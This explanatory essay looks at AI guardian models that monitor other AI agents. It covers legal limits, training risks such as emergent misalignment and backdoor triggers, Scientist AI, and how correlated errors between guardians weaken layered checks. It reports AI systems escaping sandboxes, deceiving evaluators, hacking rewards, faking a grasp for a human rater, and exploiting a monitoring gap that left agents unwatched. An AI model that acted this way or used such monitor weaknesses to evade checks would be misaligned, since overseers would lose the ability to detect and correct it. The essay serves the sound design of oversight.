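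In September 2026, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and the next day wrote that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, human reviewers passed them to the police, and prosecutors charged her with a felony. The sheriff says she told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". In August, Anthropic had reported a man who claimed to have bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he said he was joking and that the police had not charged him as of early September.

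Nobody outside these investigations can say whether the three people were dangerous. A person who reads "I got a new gun" the day after a threat has good reason to call the police, and few would want the company to stay silent. But OpenAI has said that reporting too readily can also do harm, because officers who arrive unannounced could cause a young person "distress". Its statement is quoted in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson PC, a law firm suing the company. Real attackers are extremely rare among people who write about violence, so a lower threshold for reporting will add many more harmless users than attackers to the referrals.

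Public pressure encourages companies to refer more users to the police. Missing an attacker can lead to deaths and lawsuits, while a needless police visit rarely makes the news, so a company that follows its own interests will tend to lower its threshold for referral over time. The published figures can't show whether the threshold is now too low. A useful report would give the number of users flagged, reviewed and referred, the share of referrals that the police found to be well founded, and the number of known attackers whom the company had flagged but not referred. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not said which measures it will include. Brinsa does not object to Anthropic's two reports but points out that the company's policies don't state the threshold for making one.

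OpenAI lets users appeal enforcement decisions such as bans, but its policy describes no appeal against a police referral. The company can hardly warn a potential attacker in advance, but it could tell users afterwards, once the police agree that this is safe, and send the police a correction if the referral was a mistake. It should also send the police the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies.

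### What EU law forbids and requires

The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of monitoring, and three of these bans matter most for a guardian that watches people. They have applied since February 2025, and breaking them can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Practice | What the Act forbids | What falls outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or treatment out of proportion to the behaviour | Checking conduct against a lawful rule made for that setting |
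| Crime prediction | Assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data, such as the face or voice | Medical and safety uses |

The shop may therefore check its employee's e-mail against its data policy, subject to privacy and employment law, but it may not use her webcam to judge whether she looks guilty. The ban on crime prediction probably does not apply when the company reports a user to the police for writing a specific threat, because the company is relying on something he did. The ban probably would apply to a system that picked out users only because their age and personality resembled those of past attackers.

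Other uses are legal but "high-risk". They include AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, systems that help public authorities grant or reclaim benefits, and several systems that the police use. Developers will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Organisations that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them and keep the logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before they start using such a system, and public bodies must assess its effect on fundamental rights. Since the postponement, these duties apply from 2 December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices.

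The GDPR already fills part of the gap by restricting decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows them only in limited cases, such as when a law authorises them and protects the person's rights. If a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the outcome. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if others rely on it heavily. An employer therefore can't avoid the rule by having a manager sign whatever the guardian recommends. In 2025, the court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data.

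The EU's Digital Services Act also requires a company that hosts users' content to promptly inform the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends to private conversations with a chatbot.

The AI Act might not cover a system like Robodebt. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, such as dividing a year's income by 26. Victims of a similar scheme in the EU would have to rely on the GDPR and on ordinary administrative law, which the Australian victims used to win their case.

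## Keeping the guardian itself restricted

A guardian that reads employees' e-mail or decides which commands a company's agents may run could do a lot of harm itself. People who propose such guardians answer that the restrictions make them trustworthy. Their argument needs three premises:

1. A narrow job is easier to specify and verify than a broad one.
2. A system limited to that job can still judge well enough.
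3. The limits hold when the owner retrains or updates the guardian, and when someone attacks it.

If all three are true, an owner has reason to trust the guardian more than the system it monitors, even if the same company built both.

### Verifying a narrow job

A guardian's output is easier to check than an assistant's. A guardian returns one of a few verdicts, and an expert can usually mark each one right or wrong, whereas two readers may disagree about whether an assistant's essay is good. The owner can keep the marked cases and rerun them after every change to the guardian.

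The guardian's input is harder to restrict. A guardian over a coding agent has to judge anything the agent attempts, for any user and in any programming language, so it faces almost as wide a range of cases as the agent does. The right verdict can also be hard to specify, even when the rule looks simple, as the 52 programmers who automated a speed limit found.

A guardian can give a long run of correct verdicts in testing and still have a flaw that the tests missed. If it makes no error on *n* randomly chosen cases, the owner can be 95% confident that its error rate on cases of that kind is below about 3/*n*, which is 0.1% for 3,000 cases. But the calculation covers only the kind of case that the testers drew. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that further training can produce models that misbehave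 only when the user's message contains a trigger, such as a specific word. A guardian with such a trigger could pass all 3,000 tests and then approve every theft whose description includes the word. A narrow job makes common errors easy to count, but it does little to help testers find a rare error that an attacker can produce at will.

### Limits from outside and limits from within

An owner can enforce limits on a guardian's task, information and powers without knowing how the model works internally. For example, if the surrounding software accepts only "allow" or "block", any command the guard model writes instead has no effect. Limits on capabilities and goals, however, depend on what the model has learned.

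| Restriction | How a builder imposes it | How to verify it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Software sends the guardian only cases to judge and accepts only a verdict | Have the model return something else and check that the software rejects it | Whether the verdicts are correct and honest |
| Information | Software removes parts of the record and keeps no memory between checks | Log the exact input to every check | What the model learned in training or can infer |
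| Powers | Read-only access, no network, a short list of responses | Attempt forbidden actions from the guardian's own account | Harm through wrong blocks and wrong approvals |
| Capabilities | A smaller model, filtered training data, or removal of parts of the model | Test for the unwanted skill, including after further training | Skills the testers failed to bring out |
| Goals | The choice of training data and of what training rewards | Compare verdicts on paired cases, only one of which affects the guardian | Goals that influence verdicts only in situations nobody tested |

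The form of a guardian's output affects how much it can influence the agent it monitors. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and the name of one of 32 rules carries five. A written explanation can carry far more, and the agent reads it, so a guardian with bad aims could use its explanations to instruct the agent. An owner who worries about this can pass only the rule's name to the agent, as Claude Code usually does. Even yes-or-no verdicts give the guardian some influence, because it can choose the agent's route to a goal by blocking all the other routes the agent proposes.

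Removing a guardian's memory keeps it from carrying a plan from one check to the next, but the builder also has to watch for other ways information can persist. If the guardian's explanations stay in the trajectory and it reads them at the next check, the trajectory serves as its memory, so software should strip the explanations out. Removing memory also doesn't prevent mistakes that every copy shares. Copies of one guard model will tend to misjudge the same case in the same way, even if they never communicate.

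External limits on a guardian are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* notes that frontier models have escaped their sandboxes in controlled tests and hacked into other organizations. Those models had tools. A guard model that receives text and returns one word has far fewer ways to escape than a reviewer that can run its own commands, even read-only ones, so an owner should grant a guardian lookup tools only if they measurably improve its verdicts.

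No one can read a model's goals from its configuration, so the builder has to infer them from behaviour. One test uses paired cases like those in AdaGuard's training data. In both cases, the owner has authorised an agent to shut down and replace an old program, which sorts invoices in one case and is the guardian itself in the other. A guardian with no stake in its own continuation should allow both. If it blocks only its own replacement, something is wrong. Allowing both is weaker evidence, because a capable model might recognise the test. Be Giant mentions frontier models that deceived their evaluators.

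### Broad understanding in a narrow role

Legal and ethical rules refer to the whole of ordinary life, so a model that understands them well enough to apply them will understand much else. A guardian has to know what a hospital ward is to see that a delivery note mentioning ward 6 reveals something about a customer's health. To enforce a rule against pressuring customers, it has to recognise flattery, false urgency and appeals to guilt, however the agent words them. A model that can recognise manipulation may well be able to manipulate, and much of what a guardian over coding agents must know to recognise an attack on a server would help it carry one out.

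The makers of the main guardians chose capable models because stronger models make better reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues report that, at its release, OpenAI's Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model that could do almost any office job. Small dedicated guard models are narrower, but their scores can drop to near chance on unfamiliar rules.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues from its theorems that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI system. Roughly, someone can disguise a request so that the stronger system understands it and the filter does not. This limits the comparison with a circuit breaker, which suggests that a simple guardian can be enough.

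This result is less limiting for a guardian over actions, because it can refuse whatever it can't read. Claude Code's guardian, for example, refuses a sweeping deletion whose target it can't resolve. A bank could similarly require every payment request to state an amount, a recipient from an approved list and an invoice number. A very simple program can check those three fields, however clever the agent that filled them in. The comparison with a breaker holds to the extent that the owner can force agents to express their actions in such a form. It fails for a letter to a customer, because the harm may lie in the wording, which a form can't capture.

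A limited system can judge well enough only when the rules concern recorded facts. Enforcing rules that depend on meaning takes a general model, which needs the tightest limits on what it is allowed to do because its builder has given up most of the limits on what it can do.

### Building a narrow model

Researchers have also tried to avoid the trade-off by building models with only the skills a job requires. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark studied when this is possible in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025). They used puzzles made of 64 bits (0s and 1s). In each of four easy puzzles, a neural network had to determine whether the number of 1s among four particular bits was odd or even. Each easy puzzle used a different set of four bits, and one hard puzzle required the same calculation for all 16 of those bits together. The network was given no information about which bits mattered.

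Of 40 networks trained on all five puzzles, 27 learned the hard one within 2 billion examples, typically within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the hard puzzle alone learned it within 2 billion. This is probably because a network with the easy answers can combine them, while a network without them has to find 16 relevant bits at once.

If compliance judgements are like the hard puzzle, a builder can't produce a good guardian by training on compliance cases alone. Judging whether an agent used an address without consent depends on simpler skills, such as reading a sentence and working out who did what and when. Michaud and colleagues built this dependence into their puzzles, though, and call them fairly contrived. They also point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad body of text. But a guardian has to read letters and contracts, so its task is probably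 more like the hard puzzle than like driving.

A builder could instead train a model broadly and then cut it down. Michaud and colleagues tried this by pruning, or deleting neurons that seemed unnecessary for the wanted skill. They trained networks on two families of puzzles and pruned them to keep only one. In many networks, some of the unwanted skill came back after a little retraining, because the same neurons had served both families. Pruning worked better after extra training on the wanted puzzles with a penalty that pushed the connection strengths of unneeded neurons towards zero. In the network they show, the unwanted skill then did not return at any level of pruning.

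The method has not yet been shown to produce a narrow language model. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, to specialise it in the programming language Python. This took less data than training a small model from scratch or teaching one to imitate a larger model. But deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so Python skill is apparently spread throughout the model. The researchers did not measure whether the pruned models had lost their other skills, so a model's small size is poor evidence that its abilities are narrow.

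Michaud and colleagues trace the uncertainty to an open question about intelligence. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, builders should be able to extract the few they want. If its abilities come from one general method of reasoning, it may be hard to make a narrow model that judges as well as a general one.

### Filtering the training data

A more modest aim is to keep one dangerous kind of knowledge out of a model. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained. Their strict filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. They also tried a weaker filter in the final stage, which sent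 the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. It removed only 5% of that stage's documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The models scored low on questions about the removed topics and showed no loss of other abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant text. The models remained substantially resistant to this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, typically fail within a few hundred steps. This is the best evidence that a limit inside a model can survive deliberate attempts to undo it.

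The limit applies only to what a model has memorised. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in their input, and no defence the researchers tested withstood further training combined with supplied information. This is partly useful for a guardian, because its builder could leave a hazardous subject out of the training data, supply a short reference text when a case requires it, and log each use.

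*Deep Ignorance* filtered whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens gives a better trade-off, and that the effect grows with model size. It also warns that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses.

Filtering is suited to removing knowledge unrelated to the guardian's policy, such as virology for a guardian that monitors an online shop. A guardian that screens requests for help with biological weapons could not judge them properly without virology. Filtering also requires training a model from scratch, while builders of dedicated guards usually start from an existing one.

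### Narrow training with broad effects

A natural way to make a guardian is to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a narrow task. However, narrow training can have broad effects on a model's behavior. Betley and colleagues first reported such a case in February 2025 and named it emergent misalignment.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also sometimes answered harmless questions unrelated to programming by praising Nazi ideology, giving illegal advice or asserting that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The share was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

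In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The effect also did not appear when the user in the training examples had asked for the same insecure code, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply, since an assistant that secretly plants flaws in a user's code is acting against the user. They cite other researchers who produced the effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, with up to 40% of answers misaligned.

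Changing the course of training doesn't easily prevent emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen model after every ten training steps and concluded that stopping early would not be a simple cure. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule and found no strong run that stayed better aligned while learning the narrow task equally well.

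*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers an explanation. The model's activations contain a small set of persona-like patterns before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on any of four unrelated kinds of bad data uses them. When the researchers kept these patterns out of the activations during fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the patterns to a model that had not been fine-tuned, misalignment rose to as much as 45.4%. Editing the model's weights after fine-tuning did not remove the tendency, so a builder would have to intervene during training, with access to the model's internals.

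Other researchers doubt that the effect is so stable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it sensitive to minor features of the data. When a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, most of the apparent cure came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the model misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that using a different judge or threshold to score the same answers substantially changes the measured rate. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the disagreement about stability is itself a concern for anyone who wants a guardian's character to stay fixed.

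These experiments trained coders and advisers, not guardians. A guardian trained on correct verdicts gets no examples of an assistant betraying a user, so it is probably at much less risk. The risk would rise if many of its training examples approved harmful acts, which may happen when a lenient model labels them. We don't yet know whether such labels can change a guardian's wider behaviour, but a builder can test this with little effort.

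The test should use the guardian's own format. In the experiments, misalignment was stronger when the question resembled the training examples, and some models that gave normal answers to ordinary questions gave misaligned ones when they had to write them as Python code. A guardian might therefore seem harmless in conversation and still return bad verdicts. The builder can ask it for verdicts under policies unrelated to its training and compare them with those of the model it came from.

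Reading through the training data isn't enough either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a misaligned "teacher" model that wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers discarded every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 187 (the section of the California penal code on murder). Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. Many guards learn from another model's labels and explanations, so they might pick up its faults this way. The danger is probably greatest when the two models have a common origin, which is a reason to take labels from a different model family.

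Ordinary updates can also change a guardian's limits unintentionally. Claude Code's guardian, for example, blocked far more permitted actions after testers switched it to a newer model. Limits that depend on how the model tends to behave therefore have to be tested again with every update, unlike limits enforced by software, which carry over unchanged.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, wants to build a guardian that has no goals for anyone to keep in check. In June 2025, he founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropic donors, to develop this system, called Scientist AI. An earlier paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), proposed using it to check each action of a powerful agent and withhold approval from any that are too risky.

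LawZero treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on what a system can do in the world, how strongly it pursues goals, and how intelligent it is. Scientist AI would limit only the first two. Of the five restrictions, it would keep those on powers and goals tight and drop the one on capabilities. If it worked, the owner could have a guardian that understood law and ordinary life broadly but had no goals.

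Its core is the Predictor, a model that receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes how software first sorts the training data into facts and communication acts. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a communication act, a report that someone said something, with the source and date. If a record reads "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upward", the model learns only that the society said so, and has to estimate for itself whether the claim is true. Ordinary language models learn to continue human text and may pick up its writers' aims, whereas the Predictor is supposed to explain such text without imitating it.

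To act as a guardrail, the system estimates the risk of harm twice, once if it releases an answer and once if it withholds it. The latest version, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compares the two on a logarithmic scale of odds:

increase in risk = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*b* / (1 − *b*))

Here *p* is the probability of harm if the answer is released and *b* the probability if it is withheld. The system withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor assigns a 55% probability that they would, and a 30% probability that giving the user that estimate would lead to harm. If the risk without an answer were 1%, the increase would be 3.7, equivalent to a roughly 42-fold rise in the odds of harm, and the user would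 get no prediction. For an agent's action, the system would compare carrying it out with a safe default.

This scale has a drawback for everyday compliance. A rise from one in a million to ten in a million counts about the same as a rise from 1% to 9%, because both multiply the odds by about ten. An owner weighing the harm of a wrongful block against that of a missed violation would treat those cases very differently, and could add a separate limit on the increase in probability. The rule also relies on withholding being the cautious choice, which it isn't when an agent is trying to close an exposed database.

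### The proof and its assumptions

The paper's main result, published in July 2026, concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit. They sort all possible Predictors into bands by training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any band before training, when the model's settings are random. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. Then, at every step of training:

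probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether *R* and *C* are small.

The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm requires many wrong judgements that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 10^−20,000. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

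However, errors in a neural network can have a common cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the Predictor has learned to treat a chatbot urging users to drop their friends as harmless. That single mistake could produce all 10,000 wrong judgements, and the chance of harm would then be close to 1%. This is a real possibility, because the research on personas found one small set of patterns behind bad behaviour in four unrelated domains. The design offers some protection by guaranteeing safety questions a share of the training, so a systematic misjudgement raises the training error. How much this helps is unknown, because neither *R* nor *C* can be calculated directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous Predictors among many trained models, and acknowledge that such a search could disprove the claim but not prove it.

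### Whether a useful predictor turns into an agent

Critics suspect that a predictor good enough to be useful would gradually become more like an agent. LawZero illustrates one way this could happen with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. A Predictor whose answers influence events could similarly make its forecasts come true. A broader worry is that almost any lasting goal, including accuracy, gives a capable system reasons to avoid being switched off and to gather resources.

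Bengio and colleagues reply that such behaviour develops only if training rewards it, and they design the training so that it does not. They fix the data before training begins, and the Predictor's score depends only on how well it accounts for those data. Nobody may choose between versions by how well they do after release. Events after release can enter a later version's training data, but only as ordinary records. The Predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next. LawZero calls this property consequence-invariance. In the football example, this means grading the player only on matches that ended before he joined the team, so he gains nothing by losing.

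The reply deals well with agency that training would reward. It is less conclusive about agency that arises by accident, because there it relies on the claim that *C* and *R* are small. It also depends on the restraint of whoever maintains the guardian. OpenAI, for example, sensibly monitors how often Auto-review rejects actions and how often users override it. But if a company picked its next guardian because users overrode it less, it would be selecting for verdicts that please users, which consequence-invariance forbids. The company could instead have experts decide which overridden verdicts were wrong and add those cases to the next training set, though this would cost more.

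Agency can also return through the software around the Predictor. A program that repeatedly queries the Predictor for the action most likely to reach a goal, and then takes that action, is an agent even if the Predictor has no goals of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the proof does not by itself cover such larger systems, and that LawZero is working on them. The proof also does not cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes. Honest mistakes are likely to be the most common problem for a guardian that enforces a privacy policy.

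*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* raises a different objection. By the 2025 proposal's own account, a guardrail must match the intelligence of the system it oversees, so the owner might as well use the trustworthy guardrail for the work and leave out the untrusted system. Part of the answer is that a guardian needs to examine only a small share of an agent's actions, so the two systems would not cost the same to run. Companies also already have capable agents and will keep using them. The objection is still strong if Scientist AI ever becomes as capable as its designers hope.

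This is all theory so far. The July paper leaves experiments to future work, and LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models. The Predictor's designers require training it from scratch instead of adapting an existing language model, so matching the general models that now serve as guardians will be expensive. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the Predictor with different and partly independent controls in any case.

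A builder can already separate facts from claims in an ordinary guard model's input by having software label each part with its origin. "The consent register contains an entry for 3 May" would then appear as a recorded fact, and "the customer says she consented" as something a customer said. Labeling doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the two differently, so the builder should test whether it does, using pairs of cases that differ only in the label.

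## Checking the guardian's work

A company installs a guardian because it doesn't trust the monitored system to follow the rules on its own. But the guardian is usually a language model too, and neither tests nor restrictions guarantee that its verdicts are correct. So the guardian seems to need a second guardian to check it, the second needs a third, and so on without end.

This regress depends on every checker being as doubtful as the thing it checks. An owner can avoid this by making one layer something other than an AI model, such as a short program or a person who is accountable for the result. The regress also depends on each layer having as much to check as the one below, but the load usually shrinks. In OpenAI's snapshot, the guardian refused only 7 of the 720 actions it reviewed, and a person could read those in a few minutes. But reading the refusals would reveal only false alarms,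 because any violations the guardian missed are among the 713 approvals.

### Human final authority

In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, the Etzionis avoid an endless chain of guardians by giving people the ultimate say over both the working systems and the guardians. They reason that those who build and employ AI systems should have this say because society will hold them responsible for the systems.

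This settles who decides and who answers for the harm, but it doesn't give that person the knowledge to decide well. In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, a chapter on AI systems that act on people's behalf, the investor Jaan Tallinn and the AI researcher Richard Ngo write that experts in chess and Go already struggle to tell an AI's blunders from its strokes of brilliance. They also describe an experiment in which a person rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The AI learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. The person had complete authority over the reward but still gave it for the wrong thing. Similarly, the paid testers in Anthropic's study stopped only 5% of the dangerous commands that its guardian had let through.

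People are also slow. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026), by David Rein of METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, links to an OpenAI incident that was handled fairly well by current standards. The monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run did not end for another 2.5 hours. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI, warns more generally that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough.

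Human authority therefore works best for decisions that can wait, such as changing a rule, replacing the guard model or letting a suspended agent back in. When a response is needed within seconds, an automatic mechanism has to act first and leave the situation in a state that a person can still repair.

### Fixed software as the last layer

The chain of guardians checking guardians can end with ordinary software, if it is short enough for engineers to read and test in full. Such software can't determine whether a refund is justified, but it can limit the damage from a wrong decision. If the payment system caps refunds at $2,000 a day, the shop can't lose more than that each day, even if the guardian approves every fraudulent refund. A delay before deletions become permanent, or a backup that no agent can reach, similarly limits the damage from a wrongly approved deletion.

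Software also has to produce the record that every other check relies on. Recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the logs, which Rein attributes to current AI systems still being relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. He recommends treating everything an agent writes as untrusted and protecting the systems that record and display it as carefully as any other critical security system.

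These systems have flaws, like any other software. In October 2026, METR reported that a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found an exploit agents could have used to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026). METR also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from the company's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

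Gaps in coverage reduce the value of even a good guardian. If a guardian catches 83% of the violations it sees but sees only 75% to 94% of the traffic, it catches 62% to 78% of all violations, assuming violations are equally common in the unseen traffic. An agent that looked for the gap would lower that share.

Anthropic also had gaps in its monitoring. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that it disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that the company had not noticed earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another disclosure, of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. To look for such gaps, an owner can run a daily script that sends one harmless but clearly forbidden test action along each route that agents use, and alerts an engineer if any action isn't blocked. This quickly detects a guardian that isn't running, but does little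 to test its judgement.

### The arithmetic of a second guardian

A second guardian helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Suppose each misses a share *q* of violations, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are independent, and 1 means that both guardians always miss the same cases. Then:

share missed by both = *q*² + *ρ* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

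With the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between misses | Violations missed by both | Chance that the second guardian misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 5.7% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 9.9% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 14.2% | 83% |
| 1 | 17% | 100% |

Out of 1,000 violations, one guardian would let through 170. Two guardians would let through 29 if their misses were independent, and 99 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

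Adding more guardians of the same kind soon stops helping. A correlation of 0.5 between models' misses could arise, for example, if 9.3% of violations got past every model in a family and each model missed another 8.5% of the rest at random. Two guardians from that family would both miss 9.9% of violations. Adding a third would lower the share that all of them miss to 9.3%, and it would still be about 9.3% with 100 guardians.

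These figures assume that either guardian can block an action alone, an arrangement that also increases false alarms. If each guardian wrongly blocks 0.4% of permitted actions, together they wrongly block 0.8% of them when their errors are independent and 0.6% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Auto mode's two passes, by contrast, block an action only if both flag it.

An owner can estimate the correlation by running both guardians on the same known violations and counting the shared misses. On a collection of 52 violations, two guardians that each miss 17% would share one or two misses if they were independent and about five at a correlation of 0.5. The estimate would be rough with so few cases, and it would cover only ordinary mistakes. An attacker can keep rewording a request until it passes, and wording that gets past one model may well get past a similar one, so the correlation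 under attack could be much higher.

### Why similar models share mistakes

Two models trained on the same text have the same gaps in their knowledge. If neither learned in training that a delivery to ward 6 reveals something about a customer's health, both will let the note through. Models from one company usually also share things such as the people who wrote the labelling instructions and the examples that taught the models when to be cautious. Guard models from different companies can also have learned from the verdicts of the same larger model.

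Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that shared a maker or an architecture had more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different makers. A company that buys the best model from each of two suppliers may therefore get less independence than it expects.

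A guardian related to the model it monitors might also be too lenient. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how far models' mistakes overlap and found that model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. A judge that shares a model's mistaken belief will accept the wrong answer as right, even if it doesn't recognise the model as similar or deliberately favour it. Telling the guardian to be stricter would then do little good, because it can't identify the errors they share.

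A newer experiment found no sign of leniency when the rule was explicit. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026), Vaid had one copy of GPT-5.6 Luna review programs written by other copies, some of which had cheated on a test. The reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats. Its instructions had banned this kind of cheating, and the evidence was in the code. The count doesn't show how the reviewer treated honest work, and Vaid did not compare this reviewer with one from another model family. Still, a guardian can evidently enforce a plain rule against copies of itself. The case for using a guardian from a different family is stronger when the verdict depends on interpretation, such as whether a message puts unfair pressure on a customer.

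Using a different model for the second guardian doesn't help if both guardians lack the same fact. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, most of the forbidden actions broke rules that the record didn't state, so a second guardian seeing the same record would also have had to guess. An owner who adds a second guardian will often gain more by giving it different information, such as the register of who owns each file, than by choosing a different supplier.

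### When the agent is as capable as its guardian

A circuit breaker can be simpler than the wiring it protects because its job is simple. But if an agent's work is too complicated for a simple checker, the guardian may have to be about as capable as the agent, in which case it would understand the work no better than the agent does.

Tallinn and Ngo distinguish two ways AI can help people supervise AI. One is a supervision tool, such as a program that learns to imitate human ratings or helps people interpret a model's inner workings. The other is what they call recursive supervision, in which one AI delegate supervises another, which may supervise a third.

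Their most developed example of recursive supervision is Debate, a technique proposed by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions, and a human judges which argument is more persuasive. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Neither system needs to be more capable than the other, because the check comes from their opposed interests.

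To use Debate on a payment, the owner could train one model to argue that it breaks the policy and another to argue that it doesn't. The human would have to settle only the point the models disagree on, such as whether an invoice is genuine. Tallinn and Ngo identify two bottlenecks. The debaters must be able to find the flaws in a deceptive argument, and the human must be able to judge an accusation of deception accurately. Cross-examination and real-world tests of the debaters' claims might make judging easier, but the method still needs a lot of development.

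Giving AI debaters opposing goals can overcome a model's reluctance to criticise a related model, but it doesn't supply knowledge the debaters lack. If both debaters come from the same model and neither notices that an invoice number belongs to an old order, the debate won't reveal the error to the human. An agent built on the same model as its guardian also has an advantage, because it can predict fairly well what the guardian will accept.

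A guardian that is only as capable as the agent it monitors still has some advantages. It can spend all its effort on checking one action, while the agent has to complete the whole task. It also needs to find only one flaw, whereas a dishonest agent has to get every step of a long plan approved. The owner can increase these advantages by giving the guardian facts the agent can't alter and by making the agent commit to a plan before it acts.

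Owners should also avoid training an agent for long against an unchanging guardian. Tallinn and Ngo describe experiments in which a model that had learned to imitate human ratings graded the agents. When people stopped supplying new ratings, the agents eventually found undesirable behaviour that the model still scored highly. An agent trained on a guardian's verdicts could exploit the guardian in the same way, so people would have to keep correcting the guardian as the agent's behaviour changed.

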